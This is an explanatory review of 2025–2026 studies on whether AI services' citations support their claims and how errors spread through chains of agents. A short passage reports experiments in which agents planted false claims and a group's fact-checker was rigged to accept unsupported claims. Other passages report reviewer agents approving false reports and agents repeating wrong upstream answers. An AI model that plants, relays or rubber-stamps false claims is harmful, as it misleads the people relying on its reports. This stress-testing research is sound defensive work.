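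Rao and colleagues wrote *urlhealth*, a short program that a model can call to check links while it answers. The program requests each address and reports the link as live, dead but archived, probably invented, or unknown. The model can then replace a bad link and test the new one. On 435 questions written by experts, the share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

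The remedy needs a capable model. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad. The program also could not classify 10–20% of the three larger models' links, often because a site blocked automated requests or had a paywall. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked but accessible. The experiment measured whether links opened, not whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

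### Working links, unsupported claims

For leading models in 2026, dead links are a much smaller problem than cited pages that do not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models on research questions from the benchmarks DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. An ordinary program, not a language model, split the reports into sentences and matched each sentence with its links. The researchers then fetched every cited page, and a language model judged whether it was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

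| Model | Questions with a validly cited report | Links that open | Pages on topic | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
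| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

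For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on the topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. A calling agent that only checks whether a link works, or whether the page mentions the supplier, would miss most of the failures. It also can't rely on how new or large the model is, because Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, did better than Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.6.

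These percentages probably understate support. The judge gave a zero when the page contradicted a claim, when the page lacked the facts, or when the judge was uncertain, so a score of 39% does not mean that 61% of the claims were false. The judge also considered each link separately. In the first row of the invented answer above, the register and the press release would probably both fail, although together they support the whole statement. When a link stood at the end of a passage, the program matched it with all the preceding sentences that had no link, including some that the link may not have been meant to support.

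How much of each page the judge read could matter even more. For the topic test, it read only 5,000 characters, or roughly two printed pages. The paper does not state whether the same limit applied to the support test. If it did, the judge would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence came after the cutoff. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting pages off at a fixed length makes the rate of unsupported citations appear several times higher than it is.

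The researchers do not name the judge model, and they calibrated it by reviewing only 50–100 of its judgements. The sample may also be small. They report using 130 questions, but success rates such as 93.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 questions and fit 30 per model. Small differences between neighbouring models in the table therefore mean little.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

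Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. When the limit rose from two calls to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still opened, and over 92% of the pages were on topic at every limit.

GPT-5.4 dropped sharply to 46% by ten calls, slipped to 37% by 100, and then fell sharply again to 17% by 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell 22 points in total, mostly within the first 50 calls, and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model combining many pages mixes up which fact came from which page.

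Part of the decline could come from the scoring. A report based on more pages may contain more sentences that combine several sources, and a judge that checks one link at a time would give those sentences lower scores. The starting values may also be based on very few citations. GPT-5.4's 78.6%, for example, could be 11 out of 14.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected 112,000 answers from ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. As the number of citations per answer rose, the share that misrepresented the page fell from 35% to 28%, so more citations do not always mean worse ones. This doesn't directly contradict the depth test, because an answer can have many citations without much searching. But it gives a calling agent little reason to prefer short answers in general. It is safer to conclude only that a long search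 is no reason to trust a report's citations more.

### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support from the cited pages. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches from a location in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026, and Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each one with the full text of every page its overview cited.

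The cited pages explicitly stated 84.6% of the claims and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit. In 41.9% of the overviews, every claim was supported.

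The true rate could be lower, because the researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather searches also distorted the rate, because forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers saved the page.

Two people checked 100 of the judge model's verdicts and agreed with 98, and both errors favored Google. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) gives some reason for caution about the judge. In that audit, Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with human annotators less often than the two other judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, though all three agreed with one of the annotators at least 90% of the time.

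Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites cited in the overviews was largely unrelated to whether the cited pages supported the claims. A calling agent that recognises a respected site in a link still has to check what the page says.

### Why audits disagree

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one of the sources of Onweller and colleagues' questions, has its own citation test, which produced much higher scores. A language model extracted each cited statement from a report and decided whether the linked page supported it. Four research agents of early 2025 scored between 78% (OpenAI) and 90% (Perplexity). Rao and colleagues give the benchmark's range as 78–94%, but that leaves out three of Perplexity's search models, which scored 39%, 49% and 74%. All of these scores resemble citation precision. Statements without a link do not count, so a report could score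 90% while citing nothing for most of its claims.

| Audit | Systems | What the auditors compared | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search services, 2023 | Each citation with its sentence, by people | 74.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Four research agents, 2025 | Cited statements with the linked page | 78–90% |
| Oumi | AI Overviews, early 2026 | Claims with the cited fragments of pages | 67% |
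| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, spring 2026 | Claims with the full text of all cited pages | 89% |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten search models | Sentences with the linked page, on a five-point scale | 69% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models | Sentences with each linked page, pass or fail | 24–77% |

The two audits of AI Overviews used different methods, so the 22-point gap between their results doesn't mean that Google's product improved by that much within a few months. Oumi read only the text fragments that Google's links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues read whole pages and accepted support from any page the overview cited. Oumi also asked obscure factual questions, whereas more than half of the trending searches Xu and colleagues used were about sport.

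How partial support is counted can change a result even more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in answers to open biomedical questions from three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. An auditor could thus report 37% or 84% support, depending on whether partial support counts. Some researchers use "precision" for something closer to a test of whether the source is on topic. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, instructs its judge to accept a citation if the passage supports some key points of the statement.

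The choice of judge changes the result even when the answers and the definition of support stay the same. Goo and colleagues had five automatic judges check the same answers, and the share of citations they marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the difference came from strict judges rejecting good citations. On 208 scientific claims with human labels, the strictest judge accepted only 25% of the supported claims. The judges also disagreed about which citations were bad. Of the citations that one judge flagged, between 60% and 80% were accepted by another.

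Model judges can also overstate support. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims and agreed with a model judge 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model rated the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. A published support rate is therefore hard to apply to another service unless the same judge, instructions and page texts were used for both figures.

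### What an agent gains by opening the link

When a calling agent opens a link and finds the claim on the page, it no longer has to trust that the answer service read the page correctly. It also recovers the surrounding text, such as the register's line about the northern plant. The agent can do this only if the link was kept at every handoff. Even then, several pages that support the claim may share one origin.

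The agent can also be wrong about whether a source supports a claim. In Goo and colleagues' test on the 208 scientific claims, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accepted 46% of the supported claims and 8% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, if 80% of a service's citations supported their claims, GPT-4o would accept 368 good citations and 16 bad ones out of 1,000, so about 96% of the accepted citations would be good. It would reject the other 616, even though 432 of them (70%) would be good. Rejection by a judge like this is therefore mainly a reason to check the citation again, although acceptance is strong evidence that the citation is good.

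AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task, was more lenient. It accepted 90% of the supported claims but also 46% of the unsupported ones. Under the same assumption, about 89% of the citations it accepted would support their claims, and more than half of its rejections would be correct.

Goo and colleagues show how to set the threshold for such a check so that it catches a chosen share of unsupported citations. The check scores a set of citations that people have labelled as unsupported. With 99 of these and a target of 90%, the 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold, and the agent flags any new citation that scores at or below it. On average, this catches at least 90% of unsupported citations, provided the new ones resemble the labelled ones. The researchers also set the threshold with easy examples, mostly passages from elsewhere in the same paper, and tested it on harder ones,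 where the cited text was on the topic but did not support the claim. The check caught only 37% of the harder set. An agent that checks certification dates would therefore need to set its threshold with examples like the June press release, not pages about other companies.

The likely problem with a citation depends on the service. Seo and colleagues also judged whether each cited page was a suitable type of source for its field, so a personal blog would fail for a medical question. GPT-5 cited unsuitable types in only 8.0% of cases but misrepresented 42.3% of the pages it cited. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented only 12.3% but cited unsuitable types in 30.1% of cases. An agent using GPT-5 would therefore gain most from reading the cited page, since a good source may contain the right answer even when the reply is wrong. With Claude Haiku, the reply usually matches the page, so the agent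 should check more carefully who published the page.

A model might answer from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation *faithful* only if the page supports the statement and the model relied on the page to produce it. Whether a citation is faithful hardly matters for a claim that the agent has confirmed on the page, but it matters for the other claims in the reply. If the model might have added the page afterwards, one good citation is weak evidence that the other claims came from sources at all.

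If the cited page doesn't support the claim, the service's other sources may not either. Goo and colleagues found that for most correctly flagged citations in real answers, no other passage the system had retrieved supported the claim. A purchasing agent that opens the press release and finds no date of issue should therefore look for the register before checking the remaining links.

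## What happens to an error as it passes between agents?

In the purchasing case, the June date passed from an answer service to the calling agent, which could then save it where other agents would read it. At each handoff, the receiving agent could catch the mistake, but it could also add a new one. Whether a long chain of agents ends with more errors or fewer depends on how often agents catch mistakes and how often they add them.

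### Chains with and without repair

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and no later step repairs a mistake. If the steps succeed or fail independently, all of them are right with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten steps that are each 95% reliable, that probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so about four runs in ten contain at least one mistake.

To allow for repair, let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong before a handoff. The next agent repairs a share *r* of the wrong claims and turns a share *i* of the correct ones into errors. The new share of wrong claims is:

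*e′* = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*i*

The table gives the share of wrong claims when *i* is 0.05 and *r* is either zero or 0.20.

| Handoffs | No repair, no errors at the start | Repair, no errors at the start | Repair, 40% wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.9% | 21.1% |

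If agents also repair errors, the share of wrong answers, *e*, settles where agents remove errors as fast as they add them. If each agent corrupts a correct answer at rate *i* = 0.05 and repairs a wrong one at rate *r* = 0.2, then *er* = (1 − *e*)*i*, so *e* = *i*/(*i* + *r*) = 0.05/0.25, or 20%. The share therefore rises along the chain if it starts below 20% and falls if it starts above. When a study finds that errors fall along a chain, the reason may only be that the first answers were poor.

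Several of the assumptions behind these models do not hold in real pipelines. Errors are not independent, because agents that run on the same model or read the same page tend to make the same mistakes. The rates differ by role, since a reviewer that never sees the sources can repair little. Claims also depend on one another, so one wrong number can produce a wrong percentage and then a wrong explanation. An agent that deletes a false claim lowers the share of errors but does not supply the right answer.

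The rate of new errors can also depend on what the previous agent wrote. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes at a handoff: an error spreads, the receiving agent corrects it, or the receiving agent replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Its method for estimating risk therefore learns separate effects for cases where the sending agent was correct and cases where it was incorrect.

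### From a false number to an approved conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed planted errors through a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report of 300–500 words, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each agent receives only the text from the agent before it.

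In one example, the researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no filing to check the report against, approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". The final report contains a false trend and a cause for it, neither of which was in the researcher's text.

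Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. After every stage, GPT-4o audited the output for errors without access to the true figures, and an ordinary program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text from | Form of the error | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
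|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Raw figure | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | Calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | Prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | Approved conclusion | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came when figures were turned into calculations and calculations into prose. The reviewer changed little. Singh and Pawar conclude that 23.7% of the errors survived undetected in the final report. However, neither tool can find an error in a number that the writer left out, so that share may include omitted numbers.

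Another experiment used agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and placed a check at each of the three handoffs. The check compared numbers with reference values and attached corrections for the next agent. It missed 24.6% of the planted errors after the researcher, 48.3% after the analyst and 89.3% after the writer. Singh and Pawar call these rates escape probabilities and take the last one to mean that an error embedded in prose is almost impossible to recover.

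Other results in the paper contradict that reading. In the first experiment, where nobody had corrected anything, the number-matching program found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text. The last check probably caught so few because few were left. The confidence intervals imply that each rate is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those already removed. Only 24.6% of the false numbers were still in the writer's text, so if the 10.7% that the last check caught were among them, it found about four in ten of the remaining errors.

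The checks also did not fail independently. If they had, 10.6% of the errors would have passed all three (the product of the three escape probabilities), but 23.1% did. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so adding more checks of the same kind helped much less than independence would predict.

With checks at every handoff, 16.2% of the planted errors survived to the end, compared with 60.7% without any check and 58.4% with a single check after the last agent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their end check could detect errors and not correct them, so the comparison supports only the narrower claim that a correction must arrive while some agent can still act on it.

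Even then, the next agent may not use the correct number. In 87 of 266 interventions, the false number disappeared but the correct one never replaced it. A chain can also remove errors just by leaving material out. In the unchecked chain, 39.3% of the planted numbers were missing from the final reports. Much of that loss happened at the writing stage, where the share still present fell from 92.2% to 65.9%.

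### Fewer unsupported claims, slightly lower accuracy

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found fewer unsupported claims towards the end of a chain. Its agents answered questions on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. In the financial chain, an agent saw only the latest text.

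The researchers split the answers into single claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score combines a model's judgement with how closely the claims resemble a set of reference facts. Across 250 chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two agents, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

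Deleted and damaged claims help explain how both could fall. When the researchers matched claims between successive answers, they classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as errors that remained and 7.3% as errors that got worse. The later agent deleted another 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases it damaged or needlessly removed a correct claim. Deleting a true but unusual claim can improve the hallucination score, because the score counts a claim as unsupported if it doesn't resemble any reference fact.

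The order of the models accounts for some of the improvement. GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in the main experiment and Llama-3-70B always wrote the third, because the averages for each model match the averages for each position. Llama-3-70B may have made fewer unsupported claims regardless of its position. When the researchers varied the order, the final score ranged from 0.263, with Llama-3-70B last, to 0.338, with GPT-5.3 last.

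These other orders are also better evidence that the chain itself helped. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote the first answer, but 0.326 or 0.338 when it wrote the last, after the other two models. The earlier answers therefore seem to have made it less likely to add unsupported claims, though its accuracy stayed almost the same, at 0.79.

A single model with RAG was more accurate (0.815) than the three-agent chain (0.769), but its hallucination score was worse, at 0.352. An agent that needs a correct certification date would probably gain more from a document than from having two more models rewrite the answer.

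Jamshidi and colleagues also model the chain with a formula like the repair model, in which each score is a fixed multiple of the previous score plus a constant and random variation. They leave estimating its parameters to future work. In their data, agents corrected 31.8% of claims at the first handoff and 38.6% at the second, so a single repair rate would not exactly describe even this short chain.

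Automatic scoring can also make a chain that repairs errors look worse than it is. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in a team of three agents planning a trip. An agent that warns about a teammate's wrong airport has to name that airport, and a judge that matches claims against the facts can count the warning as a new error.

### Confident errors in groups of agents

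Agents that exchange answers repeatedly can pass an error back to the agent that made it. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had groups of six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max discuss 1,317 factual questions for five rounds. Jamshidi divided the share of unsupported claims in the last round by the share in the first, so a result above 1 means the share grew.

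Without interference, the ratio was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another, so errors shrank slightly or held steady. It rose to 1.12 when two agents pushed matching false claims, 1.28 when one agent planted false claims in the first round, and 1.45 when Jamshidi made the group's fact-checker accept unsupported claims. The attack on the fact-checker also involved the most false claims, which may explain part of its larger effect.

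After one agent planted unsupported claims at the start, the share of unsupported claims rose every round, from 8.2% to 14.6%. The repair model fails here because, if *i* and *r* stayed constant, the share would fall back towards its usual level. Agents that read false claims went on to produce more of them, so *i* rose along with *e*.

More contact between agents increased the growth. Under attack, the ratio was 1.18 when each agent communicated only with its neighbours in a ring and 1.45 when a few agents acted as hubs for the rest. The share of unsupported claims was 8.2% after one round of discussion and 16.1% after ten, and it was higher in groups of twelve agents (15.7%) than in groups of three (9.4%). A group can still do better than a single model even if errors grow between rounds. In a separate comparison, 11.8% of the unprotected group's claims were unsupported, against 13.1% for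 a single model.

Stated confidence did not reveal which agents were unreliable. In one table, GPT-5.3 has an average confidence of 95.0% and an accuracy of 71.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an average confidence of 94.1% and an accuracy of 96.2%. GPT-5.3's exact figures are uncertain because another table lists its confidence as 90.2% and its accuracy as 78.1%.

Jamshidi argues that confident errors spread more easily, but the paper's results do not isolate the effect of confidence. On the paper's measure, GPT-5.3 contributed about twice as much to the spread of errors as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But GPT-5.3 also made nearly four times as many unsupported claims, which alone could explain the difference.

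Of the single defences, checking claims against outside evidence helped most, cutting the share of unsupported claims from 11.8% to 8.9%. Giving less weight to agents with a record of errors cut it to 9.7%, and excluding those agents cut it to 10.4%. Using all three cut it to 7.2%.

### Tracing errors in research systems

Planting errors in a system can show how a mistake spreads between agents, but not where mistakes normally start. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors that three open-source research systems made on their own. The systems were Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which held the top three places on the open-source leaderboard of DeepResearch Bench in May 2026.

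All three systems divide the work into similar roles. A *searcher* shortens web pages into summaries or extracts. A *researcher* combines these into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that writes the outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material that the agent had received, and assumed that this material was correct. An agent that faithfully repeated a colleague's false claim therefore passed the test. A language model, GPT-5 mini, looked for supporting passages in the input and then checked the citations. It gave each faulty sentence one of four labels:

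| Error type | What went wrong | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The input did not fully support the sentence | A claim about Japanese shoppers and food safety included details missing from the agent's notes |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence needed a passage that had no citation | A detail about a model for investment portfolios came from an uncited note |
| Uncited output | The input had a citation, but the new sentence did not | A paraphrase of Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter lost its link |
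| Insufficient citations | The new sentence omitted a citation it needed | A link supported PwC's $1 billion investment in AI, but not the investment's share of the firm's income |

Of the four error types, only a hallucination changes what the agent's input supports. With the other three, the information may be intact, but the next agent cannot trace it properly. For extracts copied word for word, the test was instead whether the full page supported the extract, since removing the surrounding text can change its meaning.

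The researchers used 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences or extracts per role for each question. Error rates varied widely between roles:

| System | Role | Model or service | Outputs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, answer from several pages | Tavily | 62.0% |
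| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts | Tavily | 3.8% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, extracts | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
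| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |

The agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest errors. GPT-5 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in MS-Agent, made errors in 0.9% of its summary sentences. The model still mattered, since gpt-oss-20b had an error rate of 14.9% on much the same task. These systems differ in too many ways to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

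Tavily's search extracts had an error rate of 3.8%, while its written answers, which combined up to three pages per query, had an error rate of 62.0%. A calling agent that received only the written answers would have started with much less accurate material than one that received the extracts.

The type of error also changed along the chain. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's errors and 31% of the orchestrator's, or about 56% and 10% of all sampled sentences. In MS-Agent, 92% of the researcher's errors were hallucinations, but none of the orchestrator's were. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that model quality explains the change better than position in the chain, because both systems give the orchestrator a stronger model. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and hallucinations were the main type of error in every role.

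### Which errors reach the final report

An error in a researcher's note does no harm if the orchestrator ignores the note. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also worked backwards from sentences in the final reports that their citations did not support. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The team tested the orchestrator first and stopped there if it had introduced the error. Otherwise, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the information.

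In AI-Q, 84.7% of the final errors began at the orchestrator, 14.8% at the researcher and 0.4% at the searcher. Most of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and 30% were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the final errors began at the orchestrator and 47.4% at the reporter. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited internal note numbers, which mean nothing to a reader, instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, all of the final errors began at the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations.

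The 84.7% means that the orchestrator, the last agent, added a fault of its own to most of the failed sentences. It does not mean that AI-Q's other agents supplied good material. The search stopped at the first fault it found, so a sentence could count against the orchestrator even if the researcher had already made a mistake. For example, if a researcher invented a certification date and gave a link, and the orchestrator repeated the date without the link, the method would record only the orchestrator's missing citation.

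Three AI-Q examples show what happened when the orchestrator inherited an error:

- Tavily's answer claimed that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data through joint databases, which none of the retrieved pages stated. The researcher repeated the claim and added links. The orchestrator kept both, so the final report cited real articles for an invented commitment.
- The researcher invented commands for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service and cited a real page of Google's documentation. The orchestrator turned them into a general statement that such scheduling was possible. The false commands were gone, but the false idea behind them was now vaguer and harder to check.
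- The researcher attached an OECD report to figures that had come from other documents. The orchestrator repeated the figures almost word for word, with the same wrong source.

In each case, the orchestrator's final report matched its notes, so an agent that checked only for that match would have found nothing wrong.

Hirsch and colleagues then separately tried two repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited. In the other, they kept the notes and told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

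| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

The gains of about five points in recall are encouraging but uncertain, because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. With the instruction, missing citations fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. The orchestrator may have started adding citations that were incomplete or that relied on uncited notes.

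In a test on 50 sentences, the automatic method chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time. Labeling errors are unlikely to explain large differences between roles, such as 0.9% and 61.6%, but they may explain small ones.

### When a chain filters errors

Passing an answer along a chain of agents can reduce errors or amplify them, and adding agents does not by itself make the answer more reliable. Errors tend to decrease when a later agent is more capable than the earlier ones or has evidence they lacked. They tend to persist or grow when each agent sees only the previous agent's text, when a step combines many sources, or when agents repeatedly read one another's mistakes.

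An agent can repeat another agent's error even when it has the evidence to answer correctly. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a single handoff with five receiving models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on five sets of questions. They gave each model the evidence alone, then the same evidence with a message containing another agent's answer. In 2,667 cases, the model could answer correctly from the evidence alone. After reading the message, it answered wrongly in 11.1% of those cases, and in as many as 32% for one combination of model and question set. The researchers examined 82 of these errors and found that 77 repeated the wrong answer given in the message.

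An agent's repair rate can therefore be lower than its own ability would suggest. But ignoring every message would be a poor remedy, because correct messages helped the same models. Removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 1.7–10.9 points on three of the question sets, while removing a correct one lowered it by 20.7–25.4 points. On a test of database queries, about 66% of the alarms from a tool for detecting wrong messages would have to be correct for acting on them to do more good than harm. On one set of factual questions, the figure was 94%.

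Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, show that differences between agents can help predict how errors spread. They measured how planted errors changed each agent's input and output, then combined these measurements along the path of the messages to predict how strongly an error would affect the final output. Across six ways of organising agents and three Qwen models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effect, compared with 0.47 for a prediction model that left out the individual agents. The predictions concern how much the output changes, not the chance that the final answer is wrong.

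Yu and colleagues also used their method to choose which agent should receive retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over the same systems without retrieval, and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent and how much came from the documents. In the purchasing case, both would support giving the register entry to the agent that places the order, so that it can compare the two dates first. Another agent that only rewrites the June date has little chance of correcting it.

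## Does agreement between AI services count as confirmation?

An agent that doubts an answer can ask a second service the same question. Suppose the purchasing agent asks two services whether the supplier's certificate dates from June 2024, and both answer yes. The more likely the second service is to repeat a mistake by the first, the less its yes adds.

### The value of a second yes

Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true and each service is right 90% of the time. If one service says the claim is true, the probability rises to 90%. If two services err independently, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They agree in 82% of cases and are right in 81 of every 82 of those, so if the second service also says the claim is true, the probability rises to 98.8%.

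Suppose the second service copies the first service's answer half the time and works independently otherwise. Both are right in 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 85.5% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%. When they agree, they are right in 85.5 of every 91 cases, or about 94%. If the second service always copies, an agreed answer is right 90% of the time, the same as the first service's answer alone.

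| Second service | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 81% | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| Copies half the time | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% | 94.0% |
| Always copies | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Copying makes agreement between services more common and less informative. An independent second service would contradict 90% of the first one's errors, but a service that copies half the time would contradict only 45%. Copying matters more for claims that start out unlikely. If a claim initially has a 10% chance of being true, confirmation from two independent services raises that chance to 90%. If the second service copies the first half the time, the chance rises to 63%, and if it always copies, to 50%.

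Two matching dates look more convincing than two matching yes answers, because independent services rarely give the same wrong date. If there were ten equally likely wrong dates, independent services would agree on a wrong one only 0.1% of the time, and an agreed date would be right 99.9% of the time. But if the second service copies the first half the time, an agreed date is right only 94.4% of the time, which is hardly better than an agreed yes with the same amount of copying.

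The idea behind these calculations is older than answer services. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava worked out how to find the truth when some databases copy from others, a problem they call source dependence. In their example, five databases list the employers of five researchers, and only one database is right about all of them. Two of the others copy from a third and add a few mistakes, so a majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

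One test for copying looks for shared mistakes. Good sources often agree on the truth, so a shared false value is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one. With a 10% error rate, ten possible false values and a dependent source that copies half the time, each shared false value multiplies the odds of dependence by about 50. Each shared true value multiplies them by 1.06, and each difference halves them. A calling agent could run this test on certification dates that it has already checked against the register. Under the same assumptions, if the agent starts with a 10% probability that two services are dependent, one shared false date raises it to 85%.

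### Why AI services make the same mistakes

Two services with different names may run on the same model. Perplexity's deep research product ran on Claude models when it was tested for DRACO, so an agent that asked both that product and Claude the same question could have been asking a Claude model twice. Such links are not always public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no public statement that connects the two models.

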